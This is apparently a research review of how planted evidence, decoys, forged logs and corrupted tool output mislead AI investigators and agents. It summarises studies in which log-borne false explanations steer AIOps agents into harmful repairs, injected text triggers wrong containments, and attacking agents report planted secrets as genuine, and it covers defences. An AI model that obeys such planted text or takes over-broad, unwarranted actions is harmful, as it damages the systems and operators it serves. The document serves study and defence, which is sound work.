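Two differences limit how far these results apply to an investigator. First, the blocking conditions relied on hard mathematical problems. In one version, the defender knew the two secret prime numbers behind an equation and so could prove that it had no solution, but the agent could not. An intruder can't put such a puzzle into a sign-in record, but can choose explanations that are hard to refute for other reasons, for example because the relevant records belong to a contractor or have expired. Second, a bug hunter can prove a find by making the program crash, so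 a decoy can waste its time but cannot become a confirmed bug. An investigator usually has no such test, which makes it more vulnerable because it can accept a decoy explanation as its verdict.

### When an agent ignores the alternatives

An agent that needs only one answer may never look at the alternatives. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) set up a mock web service with a diagnostic page that leaked a working key to protected records, along with decoys such as a backup file containing a fake key. The subjects were small attacking models, so the results are at most indirect evidence about investigators. In two sessions with decoys, a model of 9.7 billion parameters ignored them all, read the real key and exported the records in six calls. The same model failed in the one session without decoys because it kept trying wrong addresses, so a single run is weak evidence.

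Ghifiardi then compared three versions of the service with a 4-billion-parameter model, in 20 sessions each. The model exported the records in every session with the leak open, and in none when the leak was closed or a fake key replaced the leaked one. The fake key therefore prevented no more exports than closing the leak did. But the model used the fake key in 19 of the 20 sessions that included it, and the service detected this and cut off the model's access.

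Different tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues. Ghifiardi's attacker needed only one way in and could stop once it found one. The bug hunters were looking for as many bugs as possible, so every plausible candidate competed for their time. An investigator could resemble either, depending on when it stops. Planted alternatives affect an investigator that accepts the first explanation that fits only if it meets them before the true one, while an investigator that has to rule out every rival before it reports must spend effort on all of them. The position of a planted record also matters, since the fake key on the model's path worked and the earlier decoys beside the path did not.

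In a trial with several agents, Ghifiardi included a legitimate agent that already held the correct key. That agent found the fake key, chose it over the correct one and lost its access. This was a single trial with a small model, but it suggests that a company's own agents can leave traces that look like an intruder's. An investigator would then face several plausible explanations even if nobody had planted any.

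### Surplus evidence in fault diagnosis

Fault diagnosis is closer to an investigator's work because the agent reads the same kinds of telemetry and names a cause, though nobody is trying to deceive it. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) reports 48,000 diagnoses by six openly available models of failures in two cloud applications. The models received prepared alerts from logs, metrics such as memory use, and traces of calls between services.

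Withholding the trace alerts often improved accuracy. The share of diagnoses with the right component and the right type of fault rose by at most six or seven percentage points, and the share with a possible path for the fault through the system rose by up to 28. The trace alerts were numerous and noisy, and they obscured rarer signals that mattered. The models also concentrated on calls between services and overlooked other connections, such as two services running on the same machine. Withholding metrics or logs, however, usually made the diagnoses worse. Since genuine but uninformative alerts were enough to distract these models, an intruder who can generate many of them might not need to forge anything.

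The number of possible answers also seemed to matter. The smaller application had 24 components and 5 types of fault, and the best model named the right component and fault type in its first three guesses in 36% of cases. The larger application had 60 components and 15 types of fault, and the best result was 9%. Random guessing would have scored about 6% on the smaller application and 0.4% on the larger one, so the greater number of possible answers could explain the whole drop. The two applications also differed in other ways, and all six models were well behind the strongest available in 2026.

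Riddell and colleagues catalogued 16 kinds of reasoning failure, several of which correspond to endings described above. Some models fixed on one hypothesis too early or chose evidence arbitrarily, and others repeated the same reasoning without progress. In the workflow that required a plan before any action, the two smallest models failed to complete 87.3% and 77.3% of their runs, mostly because they ran out of permitted steps or could not revise the plan. This kind of paralysis came from the models' limited ability, not from deception.

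*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) gives the best example of an arbitrary pick. It studied an agent that writes code to search metrics, logs and traces for the cause of a failure within a 30-minute window. The agent often did not examine some of the files, and it tended to choose the first anomaly it found. People have a similar tendency to generalise from a few observations, which the U.S. Army lists among the limits of human information processing that a deceiver can exploit. A deceiver may gain no more from planting seven explanations than from planting one that such an agent is sure to find first.

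### Delay or hasty containment

Military doctrine expects that a target facing too many possibilities will delay, freeze or disperse its forces. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) found a different failure among models with the authority to act. It simulates an intrusion in which an attacker sends a deceptive email, uses stolen credentials, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to remove it. The defending model can query logs and read alerts and emails. It can also isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account. It has 15 steps, and the attacker keeps advancing unless the model contains the intrusion.

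Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each at the hardest of three levels:

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment | Containments preceded by trusted evidence about the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 42.9% |
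| Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 39.2% |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often also contained innocent machines, domains or accounts, taking a little over four wrong actions for every ten correct ones. Doctrine does not list such over-broad containment among the expected effects. The experiment also shows inaction, as Sonnet 4.5, which waited longest, took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes. An intruder could probably cause more delay against Sonnet 4.5 and more disruption against GPT-5.2. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the rates may no longer hold.

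It is less clear whether ambiguity caused the wrong containments, because every scenario contained prompt injection and Barnes had no comparison group without it. An injection counted as successful if the model issued a command containing text, such as a machine name, that appeared only in the injected material. Crude injected orders succeeded in 0% to 7% of cases, orders phrased to suit the security setting in 15% to 25%, and complex or multilingual orders in 0% to 10%.

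Even if every successful injection led to a wrong containment, the three rates combined would account for at most 32 of GPT-5.2's 82.5 percentage points and 20 of Sonnet 4.5's 45. For each of the four models, at least a quarter of the episodes included a wrong containment that the counted injections don't explain. Ambiguous evidence may have caused some of these, but so may a habit of acting early or the instructions, which listed every containment tool with examples of its use. An injection may also have influenced a model without leaving any copied text. A fair test of ambiguity's effect would remove the injections and vary only the number of plausible suspects.

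Research on other tasks suggests that hesitation and haste can have the same cause. According to the review of earlier work in *Inducing Overthink* (2026), Cuadron and colleagues found that models doing software engineering sometimes reason at length instead of testing anything, and then stall, take unwarranted actions or give up early. Fan and colleagues found that when a problem lacks a necessary premise, reasoning models tend to repeat the same reasoning instead of abstaining. An investigator faces a similar problem when its logs don't contain enough evidence to settle the question.

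Dispersal has the best support of the doctrine's three predictions, since the bug hunters spent up to half their effort on decoys. The evidence for paralysis comes mainly from small models and from tasks without a deceiver. Delay certainly follows if the investigator checks the explanations one after another, but a model with containment tools may act long before it has checked them all.

### Decoys that only add computation

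A deceiver can also make a model reason for longer without giving it any new explanation to consider. Kumar and colleagues hid unrelated problems in web pages and other documents that a model consulted to answer a question, along with instructions that gave it a reason to solve them. This is prompt injection rather than planted evidence. It increased models' reasoning text up to 46-fold on one set of questions, but the answers mostly stayed the same, so a user would notice little beyond the delay.

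The hardest problems did not use the most tokens. Three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku puzzle and 8,923 on a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that puzzles with many small, easily verified steps give a model more opportunities to check its work and go back. If this also holds for logs, an investigator would use more tokens on an explanation with many small details to confirm than on a single baffling one.

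One of their tests resembles an investigation. Nine models had to solve murder mysteries from long stories, with and without an unrelated problem inserted. With the problem inserted, their reasoning was 2 to 11 times as long. Accuracy fell by 2 to 14 percentage points for eight models and rose by 8 points for the other. Each model was tested on about 50 stories, so most of the individual changes could be chance, but declines in eight of the nine models suggest that the extra reasoning made the answers somewhat worse.

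The attack also worked on coding agents, though the increases were smaller for some. The largest increases were 2.8 times for Claude Code, 4.3 for Codex and 12.7 for OpenCode, and the programs they wrote still passed every test. In a variant closer to planted evidence, Kumar and colleagues added irrelevant detail to pictures, such as an unusual art style or facts in Swahili. Reasoning grew only 1.5 to 2.7 times. Some of those pictures also contained small tasks, so the result does not show what irrelevant information alone would do.

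### Why a machine is not a tired analyst

A human analyst who has already checked six explanations may be too tired to check the seventh properly. A model does not tire, and a company can run several copies at once. If eight copies each check one explanation in a separate context, the total reading in the cost example falls from 38.6 million tokens to about 5 million. The agent in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) investigated ten controlled intrusions in a cloud environment, reconstructed nine completely and delivered each report in four to five minutes. At that speed, eight investigations would take up to 40 minutes in sequence but about five in parallel.

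Someone still has to compare the eight reports. If each copy concludes that its own explanation fits the evidence, the parallel search has removed most of the delay without reducing the ambiguity. Splitting the work may also hide a contradiction between two records if no copy reads both. A single investigator that reads every record avoids this problem, but only if all the records fit in its context.

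The company also pays for every query. If it limits its daily spending, an intruder can try to use up the budget on a false alarm before starting the real intrusion, so that later alerts are delayed or get only a brief review. A human team has limited hours too, but its cost does not usually rise with every page it rereads.

Repetition also affects people and models differently. The U.S. Army describes how the Germans jammed British radar at the same time every day in early 1942, until the operators blamed the interference on the atmosphere and three warships escaped from Brest. A model that starts each case with an empty context cannot get used to a pattern in this way, unless the company gives it notes from earlier cases. If every night for a month an intruder sets off an alert that the model can't resolve, the model will examine the thirtieth as carefully as the first, but the person who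 receives its escalations probably won't.

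## How planted evidence leads an investigator to one false conclusion

A misleading deception succeeds when the investigator settles on one false account and stops checking it. In the probability model, the intruder did this by planting three forged items that all pointed to one entry route. The investigator was assumed to believe each item and find nothing to refute it. Experiments on news claims, error logs and attacking agents show when language models accept such false accounts, but none tested an intrusion investigator.

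### What makes a false account convincing

A misleading story works best if it fits what the target already believes. This is Magruder's principle, the first of ten maxims that American intelligence analysts drew from game theory, historical cases and social science. An older U.S. Army manual hosted by the Federation of American Scientists explains that this works because people tend to perceive what they expect. A deceiver who knows those expectations can use them as leverage, which the manual calls "mental jujitsu".

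In the worked case, the investigator's prior expectation can reduce the number of items the intruder has to forge. If the investigator starts with all four routes equally likely, two forged items raise the probability of the web server route to only 0.88. The investigator acts at 0.9, so the intruder needs a third item. Now suppose the company's last few intrusions all came through the web server, so the investigator starts out thinking that route is nine times as likely as any other. The same two items then raise its probability to 0.985. The expectation replaces the third forged item, which leaves one fewer forgery for anyone to detect.

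An automated investigator gets its expectations from its training data, its instructions, any notes on earlier cases and the alert itself. In the case of the 3,000 downloaded files, the alert names the engineer's account, so the engineer is an obvious suspect before the investigator runs its first query. An intruder who stole the password only has to strengthen this suspicion.

Planted evidence can mislead an investigator by appearing to corroborate other evidence. The intruder might use the stolen account to make a few smaller downloads in the preceding weeks and search the company's files for a competitor's name. The service would record all of this accurately. The search would suggest a motive and the downloads a rehearsal, and an investigator that treats these records as independent would multiply their weights, as in the piled case.

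A single contradictory record can outweigh all the planted evidence. Suppose the investigator in the piled case finds a record that is a thousand times less probable if the intruder used the web server than if they used any other route. The weights change from 9:729:1:1 to 9:0.729:1:1, and the stolen password is again the most probable route, at 0.77. Proof that the engineer was in surgery at 02:14 would similarly undermine the story about the engineer. The intruder therefore has to consider everything the investigator might look up, and a story with few checkable details may be safer than one with many.

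### Evidence revised until it contradicts nothing

An experiment on news claims suggests that removing contradictions matters a great deal. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MisBelief, a test built from verified news articles in eight subject areas, including health, technology and sport. GPT-4.1 used the articles to write false claims at three levels of difficulty. Easy claims contradict known facts outright. Medium claims mix accurate context with invented details. Hard claims stay close to the article but distort its conclusion through a small shift or omission. The test has 200 claims per level in each area, for a total of 4,800.

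GPT-4.1 then filled three roles to fabricate evidence for each claim. As the planner, it drafted several supporting pieces, such as an invented expert statement. As the reviewer, it checked each piece for conflicts with widely known facts, and as the refiner, it rewrote the piece to remove the conflicts but keep the false message. It repeated the review and rewriting until the piece passed or reached the round limit.

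Wan and colleagues asked six models, one of them with its reasoning both on and off, to rate their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). These are the average ratings for the hard claims:

| Model | Claim alone | With the planner's drafts | After one round of revision | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 3.80 | 4.07 |
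| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.55 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.69 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning on | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning off | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

Wan and colleagues report an average increase in belief of 93.0%. The increase in points is easier to interpret, because the percentage depends on where the scale starts. GPT-5's belief in the hard claims rose by 102% on a scale from 1 to 5, but the same answers on a scale from 0 to 4 would give 210%. Either way, GPT-5 went from clear disbelief to fairly strong belief.

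The planner's drafts barely changed the ratings and made some models more sceptical. One round of revision then sharply raised the models' belief in the claims, although the drafts had supported the same claims. The most likely reason is that revision removed contradictions, since the reviewer looked for conflicts with known facts, but the refiner may also have made the text more persuasive in other ways.

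The number of pieces mattered less. One fully revised piece raised GPT-5's belief by 85.4%, and each further piece added less. In the worked case, by contrast, every forged item multiplies the odds by the same factor. The models may have discounted pieces that looked like the work of one author, or their belief may already have been near the top of the scale.

Wan and colleagues also conclude that larger models can be more susceptible, but their evidence for this is weak. Qwen2.5-72B ended with ratings 4.8% higher than Qwen2.5-32B, but it also started higher. On the hard claims, the larger model's ratings moved by 1.29 points and the smaller model's by 1.79.

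Wan and colleagues' comparison of Qwen-turbo with reasoning on and off is cleaner. After three rounds, the model's belief was 23.1% higher with reasoning on, even though reasoning had made it slightly more sceptical of the bare claims. They suggest that a reasoning model elaborates on the premises it is given and gives more weight to their coherence than to its prior knowledge. This is a hypothesis about a result from one model, and the pattern may not hold for others. GPT-5's final belief, for example, was slightly lower than that of the much older GPT-3.5-turbo.

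The false evidence also changed what the models recommended. Wan and colleagues asked them 800 questions that a member of the public might ask, such as whether to get vaccinated. After the researchers added the evidence, GPT-5 changed 29% of its recommendations and Qwen2.5-72B changed 37.6%. GPT-5 often replaced cautious advice with riskier advice.

An investigator can query other records to test a story, whereas these models had to judge the text alone. But a model's training data covers a good deal about health and sport and almost nothing about one company's engineers, so it would detect fewer conflicts in a forged log than in a forged news report. GPT-5's rating for the easy claims reached only 2.86, even though those claims contradicted facts that were probably in its training data. If an intruder invents a colleague's grudge against the company, the story contradicts nothing in that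 data.

### An analyst that names the intent

As a remedy, Wan and colleagues had a second model read each piece of evidence and write a note about the likely intent behind it, for example that it cites facts selectively. The first model then read the note, followed by the evidence. This method, which they call Deceptive Intent Shielding, reduced average belief by 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on the pair of models.

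The remedy reversed only part of the rise in GPT-5's belief. On the hard claims, belief fell from 3.91 to 2.81 with GPT-4.1 as the analyst (reversing about 56% of the original rise), to 3.37 with a second copy of GPT-5 (about 27%), and to 3.51 with Qwen2.5-72B (about 20%). GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, which may be why it detected the intent best, and a company can't count on having the same model as the intruder.

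The results also leave unclear whether the analyst detects deception or just casts doubt on whatever it reads. Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the fabricated pieces to show that their intent is recognisable, and it found that about 99% supported the claim. But honest evidence for a true claim also supports it, so this test doesn't separate deceptive evidence from honest evidence. Their main results come only from fabricated evidence, so a note that made models distrust everything would have scored just as well. An investigator that distrusted everything would also dismiss genuine evidence, as intelligence services did in the survey that Daniel and Herbig cite.

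### False explanations in error logs

AIOps (AI for IT operations) agents do work closer to an investigator's. They diagnose faults in computer systems and then propose or carry out repairs. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) showed that an outsider with access only to the public website could steer these agents into harmful repairs.

The attacker sends requests that are bound to fail, each containing a short, plausible but false explanation of the failures, followed by a recommended repair. This text ends up in the error logs, and the burst of errors sets off the alert that starts the agent.

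Pasquini and colleagues attacked three test applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel reservation system). Two designs of agent maintained each application, running on either GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to induce one of three harmful repairs: installing software from a source the attacker controls, returning to an older version with a known flaw, or weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations of application, agent design, model and repair five times. In 90% of the 180 trials, the agent recommended or carried out the attacker's repair. A separate model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and a manual check of 20 trials found no errors.

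The stronger agent design with GPT-4.1 still failed in 82.2% of its trials. The attack also worked in 11 of 15 trials in which the agent inspected the system on a schedule, without an alert to prompt it.

The forgeries were crude. A log entry might contain a full sentence about the cause of the errors in place of a username, which no legitimate process would write there. GPT-4.1 detected such oddities somewhat more often than GPT-4o, but both usually accepted the planted explanation.

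Agents also added supporting details to the false story on their own. In one run, the attacker planted text that blamed the web server's poor support for a security protocol. The agent added the server's exact version number, which it had found in the system, not in the attacker's text. A person reviewing the report would see an accurate, specific detail beside the false cause. Misleading deception can thus gain support that the deceiver never planted, because the investigator looks for details that fit.

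The agents had little evidence against the story, though. The applications were working properly, and the correct diagnosis was that the errors came from the attacker's bad requests. No real fault had left traces pointing to a different cause. The attack might succeed less often during a real failure.

### Evidence or advice

The text in these trials only partly fits the definition of planted evidence. The false cause comes close, but it states a conclusion outright, whereas the agent draws its own conclusion from a forged record. The recommended repair doesn't order the model to do anything, but it is close to prompt injection because it advises the action the attacker wants.

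Pasquini and colleagues also tried ordinary prompt injection. They attached the harmful repair to ten well-known openings, such as a command to disregard earlier instructions, and ran each three times against the combination that had been easiest to attack. None succeeded. The agent recognised the text as malicious in 53.6% of the runs, ignored it in 42.9%, and ran out of steps in the rest. The repair usually worked when it followed a plausible cause instead of a command or a pretext. Of three commercial and academic tools for detecting prompt injection, two missed all of the plausible texts and the third caught 15%.

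Pasquini and colleagues report no trial that presented the false cause without also recommending a repair. Such a trial would have been hard to score, because they counted an attack as successful only if the agent chose the attacker's repair. The 90% figure therefore measures how often an explanation and a recommendation together lead the agent to choose that repair. Planted evidence alone would probably do so less often, since the agent would have to think of the harmful repair itself.

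For the engineer's account, an attacker would do the equivalent by writing in the logs that a backup job had caused the downloads and recommending that the investigator close the alert. If the attacker only plants records that resemble a backup job, the investigator has to infer more on its own. That could make the attack less effective, but it could also make it more effective because no field contains a suspicious sentence.

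### Hiding the text that outsiders can write

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, that keeps outsiders' text away from the agent. Before the agent starts work, the defender sends a unique marker through every input that a user can reach, then searches the logs, metrics and traces for it. An outsider can write to any field that contains the marker. For each kind of entry, a language model then writes a template that identifies these fields.

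When the agent later requests telemetry, a filter replaces the contents of the untrusted fields with neutral labels such as "User#12". The same content always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused twenty errors. Human operators keep access to the original text.

The setup produced 228 templates for the three applications. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated the attacks, none succeeded. The filter hardly affected ordinary work. The agent attempted 12 tasks with real faults three times each, and it succeeded in 17 of 36 attempts with the filter and 18 of 36 without it.

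The defence depends on the defender finding every input. Pasquini and colleagues admit that a template may fail on entries with no regular structure. The defence also can't stop an attacker who reaches the agent by another path, such as a malicious tool.

The filter would be less suitable for an intrusion investigation. It works for faults because text from users seldom helps to explain them, but the path an intruder requested or the user-agent string of their software may be the best trace of an attack. Hiding these fields would remove the genuine name of a hacking tool as well as the forged name of the backup software. The filter would also miss misleading records that contain no text chosen by the intruder, such as a sign-in with a stolen password. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on automated security investigators as well, but they did not test the attack or the defence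 on one.

### Attacking agents that reported fake secrets

In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had the defender plant the evidence and the attacking agent judge it. Before an attack, a language model read a web application's source code and planned decoy pages and false credentials. Once a visitor opened a decoy, used a false credential or attacked a target predicted in the plan, a router silently sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, which contained a fake secret.

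The main attacker was ARTEX, an open-source attack framework that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. It ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ARTEX compromised the real application in 20 of 40 tasks and in 15 of 20 tasks from a second set when no deception was used, but in none of them when it was.

Roh and colleagues also examined what ARTEX told its operator. In 55 of the 110 valid runs with deception, the value that their software extracted as the supposed secret was a planted one:

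| What ARTEX did with the planted value | Runs |
|---|---|
| Reported it as genuine | 30 |
| Recorded it but expressed doubt | 7 |
| Left it in raw tool output and never recorded it | 18 |

The fake values appeared in half of the valid runs and led to false findings in 27%. In 20 of the 30 runs with a false finding, ARTEX had no working attack on either copy, so the decoys alone produced its result.

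ARTEX identified suspect evidence through consistency checks. In one run, a page returned the same secret for every request, even for a connection that should have failed, and ARTEX concluded that the page was unreliable. But it did not always treat related items as suspect. In 10 runs it labelled at least one item a decoy in its report, and in 5 of these it still presented another planted value as genuine. In one case it labelled a leaked administrator password a decoy after the login failed, then reported that a secret key from the same file was real.

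Under the probability model, this is a mistake because finding one forged value in a file makes it much more likely that the same person forged the others, so an investigator should give them less weight. ARTEX seems to have judged each value separately, although Roh and colleagues did not reconstruct the order in which it found them. An investigator could make the same error by rejecting one forged log entry and trusting the next ten from the same machine.

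ARTEX's attacks also worked on the isolated copy in 61 of the 120 tasks with deception. These attacks looked successful to ARTEX, and further tests on the copy would have supported that conclusion. A successful test proves nothing if the deceiver controls the machine it runs on, as when an investigator checks a suspicious record by querying a server that the intruder controls.

The second attacker, Claude Opus 4.8, never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs with deception. This doesn't show that it is harder to fool, because it was told to note any decoys it saw and to write down the one value it believed to be the secret. For ARTEX, the researchers' software took the first value of the right form from its findings, report or command output. Both attackers were told to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts, which evidently did not protect ARTEX. The counts are rough, because Roh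 and colleagues kept one run per task and classified the reports with a language model's help and no second coder.

### Olympic Destroyer, a false flag among other clues

In February 2018, a destructive program called Olympic Destroyer attacked computers at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The case shows how a false flag can deceive human experts, and it involved both ambiguity-increasing and misleading deception.

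Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (14 February 2018) concluded that the first clues, similarities with other malicious programs, had produced many leads but no firm answer. Its analysts thought that unrelated code might have been mixed deliberately to dilute the evidence and confuse researchers, which would be ambiguity-increasing deception. Cisco Talos, a security research group, listed several suspects but noted that the similarities could have an innocent explanation, since two groups may take code from the same source, as ordinary programmers do.

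Kaspersky's *The devil's in the Rich header* describes how the security company's analysts investigated Olympic Destroyer, with access to an affected server in a Pyeongchang hotel. Colleagues at other firms had already mentioned Chinese groups and Lazarus, a group that researchers link to North Korea. The analysts found that Olympic Destroyer and an earlier Lazarus program erased files in a similar way, overwriting them with zeros in blocks of 4,096 bytes. But the Lazarus program also renamed each file before deleting it, so they considered the similarity weak evidence of a connection.

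They then looked at the Rich header, a little-known block of data that Microsoft's development tools leave in a program file to record which tools built it. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in earlier Lazarus programs and, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek, appeared in no other file in Kaspersky's database. This match, together with other similarities, led the analysts to a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible.

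Kaspersky's analysts reconsidered because of evidence from outside the file. At the site in South Korea, they found that the motive and several of the methods did not suit Lazarus. They went back and checked the header's features one by one against the program, and discovered that the header did not match the code it was supposed to describe. Someone had forged it to match the Lazarus fingerprint.

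The possibility of forgery limits how strongly a unique fingerprint counts as evidence. Suppose Lazarus would always leave this header and another group would leave it only by forging it. If the other group had a one in a hundred chance of forging it, the header would favour Lazarus by a factor of 100, however rare it is in the database. An analyst who never considers forgery treats that factor as almost unlimited.

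The scattered similarities raised doubt about who was responsible, which the header removed. The doubt may even have made the header more convincing, since one exact match stands out more when every other clue is weak. After Kaspersky exposed the forgery, the analysts still had to choose among the other suspects, much as Daniel and Herbig would expect when a misleading deception fails.

An automated investigator with a tool that compares files against a database would have found the same exact match. To discover the forgery, it would have had to doubt that match and inspect the program's code. The reasons for doubt were the motive and evidence at the site, which are unavailable to an investigator that sees only the file.

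### Imitating a group's methods

An intruder can create a false flag without forging any files, by copying another group's methods. Analysts identify groups partly by how they steal passwords and move between machines, and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue, lists the methods that researchers have documented for each group. The logs would accurately record what the intruder did, but an investigator who inferred the culprit from the methods would blame the wrong group.

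Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, tested whether an AI agent could do this. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a capable group that often works for a state.) They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the catalogue profiles of five groups and let them attack two simulated networks that other AI agents defended. The attackers took over machines in all ten attacks on the company network, but all ten attacks on the military network failed or ended in a stalemate.

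For the company network, Balassone and colleagues calculated precision, the share of the methods an agent used that appear in the profile of the group it was imitating:

| Imitated group | Methods in the profile, out of those observed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 33 of 41 | 80% |
| APT28 | 32 of 45 | 71% |
| APT41 | 27 of 42 | 64% |
| APT44 | 25 of 42 | 60% |
| Lazarus | 21 of 38 | 55% |

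Balassone and colleagues argue that this is close enough for an analyst to mistake the agents for the real groups. But many methods, such as scanning a network or guessing passwords, appear in the profiles of several groups. Showing that an agent resembled APT28 in particular would also require its precision against the other four profiles, which they don't report. If the agent imitating APT28 matched APT29's profile just as well, the 71% figure would be weak evidence of whom an investigator would blame.

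Their other findings suggest the agents looked alike. All of them began with the same steps, and in eight of the ten attacks on the company network they took over the defenders' management software, which none of the profiles mentions. Differences between the groups appeared only late in an attack. Some of the real groups use custom-built malicious software or try to erase their traces, but none of the agents did either. Balassone and colleagues write that the agents bore little resemblance to their assigned profiles and that defenders would struggle to tell them apart because they were "too generic".

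These two readings imply different kinds of deception. A faithful imitation would mislead an investigator into blaming a particular group, while a generic attack would leave the investigator unable to tell which of many groups was responsible. The second reading seems better supported, at least for the early stages of an attack. On that reading, the agents would increase ambiguity without anyone intending it, because different attackers use the same model and tools.

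The experiment did not test whether human analysts or automated investigators named the wrong group. Balassone and colleagues cite earlier work by Mezzi and colleagues, who found that language models are inconsistent and overconfident when they attribute attacks, especially with few labelled examples. A direct test would give the logs from the ten successful attacks to several investigators and count how often each one named the imitated group, another group or none. Most of the experiment's authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent framework and one of the defending models and offers that model to governments and defenders, though they declare no competing interests.

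## An experiment that separates paralysis from persuasion

An investigator that gives no verdict and one that gives the deceiver's verdict both score zero for accuracy. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) counts these failures separately for language models that judged network traffic from the reports of four detection tools. When Zhang falsified one tool's report, the models often abstained and almost never repeated the false answer. When three tools gave the same false answer, the models repeated it in about half the cases. This is the closest test so far of the difference between ambiguity-increasing and misleading deception, although the two conditions also differ in the number of false reports.

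### Four detectors and a shared false label

Zhang used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of traffic from a laboratory network. Each item is a flow, which summarizes one network connection in 82 measurements. Each flow belongs to one of six families: ordinary traffic (labelled "benign"), denial-of-service attacks from one machine, denial-of-service attacks from many machines, scans for open ports, password guessing, and traffic from hijacked machines ("bots").

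Four detectors reported on each flow. A random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, identified the right family for more than 99.99% of test flows. A small decision tree, standing in for a system of written rules, was right for 99.3%. An isolation forest, which learns only what ordinary traffic looks like, could report only "benign" or "anomalous" and was right for 81.3%.

Zhang then falsified the reports of one, two or three detectors. The corrupted detectors reported attacks as benign. For a benign flow, they all reported the same randomly chosen attack, except the isolation forest, which reported an anomaly. In the persistent conditions the same detectors stayed corrupted for a whole block of flows, and in the sporadic ones the choice of detectors changed from flow to flow. The false reports carried confidence scores typical of the detector's correct reports, so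 the scores didn't reveal which reports were false. These false reports resemble planted evidence more than prompt injection, but here the deceiver controls the tools' output instead of writing into the logs.

The main models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each flow, the model received a table with every detector's type, training data, output and confidence, and chose one of the six families or abstained. It could not query anything. Each model judged 210 flows per condition, 35 from each family. The ranges below cover the persistent and sporadic conditions:

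| Corrupted detectors | Model | Correct | Followed the false label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Qwen-7B | 100% | – | 0% |
| 0 | Llama-8B | 97% | – | 3% |
| 1 | Qwen-7B | 64–72% | 2% | 26–34% |
| 1 | Llama-8B | 50–54% | 0% | 46–50% |
| 2 | Qwen-7B | 29–34% | 17–19% | 49–52% |
| 2 | Llama-8B | 16–21% | 7–10% | 69–77% |
| 3 | Qwen-7B | 7–8% | 49–52% | 40–44% |
| 3 | Llama-8B | 0% | 39–40% | 60–61% |

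The last column is 100% minus the other two. Zhang's abstention figures show that it consists almost entirely of abstentions for one and two corrupted detectors, and the same is probably true for three.

Abstention peaked with two corrupted detectors, when the tools were most evenly split. With three, the models abstained less and followed the false label more, though Llama-8B still abstained more often than it followed. A majority vote would have followed the false label every time with three corrupted detectors. By abstaining, the models avoided about half of these wrong verdicts, but they hardly ever reached the right one.

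When one detector was corrupted, the other three often did not all contradict it. A majority vote followed the false label in 28–29% of these flows, which could not happen if the other three had all been right. The isolation forest probably missed many attacks even when it was not corrupted, and so sided with the corrupted detector. If all of the vote's errors came from two-against-two ties, which Zhang broke at random, more than half of the flows were ties. In that case, some of the models' abstentions were responses to an even split rather than to a lone dissenter. Even so, a vote weighted by the reported confidences was right for 99% of the same flows, so the table contained enough information to label nearly all of them correctly.

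### Confidence and counting

To test whether a false report is more persuasive when its stated confidence is higher, Zhang kept one detector corrupted and changed only the confidence it reported. Qwen-7B abstained on 1% of flows when the false report had a confidence of 0.5 and on 13% at 0.99. It abstained on 25–34% when the false report used scores from the detector's correct reports, which were nearly certain. The larger Qwen-14B abstained more at every level (29–48%). No model followed the false label in more than 9% of flows. Raising the confidence of a single false report to make it more convincing may therefore only increase ambiguity.

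Disagreement among uncorrupted detectors could have the same effect. Zhang collected 300 flows on which they disagreed. Two standard statistical methods for combining unreliable sources were right on at least 99% of them, but Llama-8B abstained on 63%. An intruder who knew which traffic makes the detectors disagree might be able to paralyse such an investigator without forging anything.

The models' written reasons suggest that they counted tools. When they abstained on corrupted evidence, they cited conflict between the tools in 94% of their reasons, even where three of the four agreed. When they followed the false label, they cited the number of tools that agreed in 95%. A model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its answer, but these reasons match the pattern in the table.

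Zhang also asked the models to reason step by step before answering. With one corrupted detector, this raised Llama-8B's accuracy from 50–54% to 86–88% and made no consistent difference to Qwen-7B's. With three corrupted detectors, it raised the share of flows in which the two models followed the false label from 39–52% to 50–61%. On the honest disagreements, where the evidence favoured the truth, it lowered Llama-8B's accuracy from 37% to 23%. This drop is evidence against the idea that reasoning makes a model less hesitant and moves it towards whichever answer has more support.

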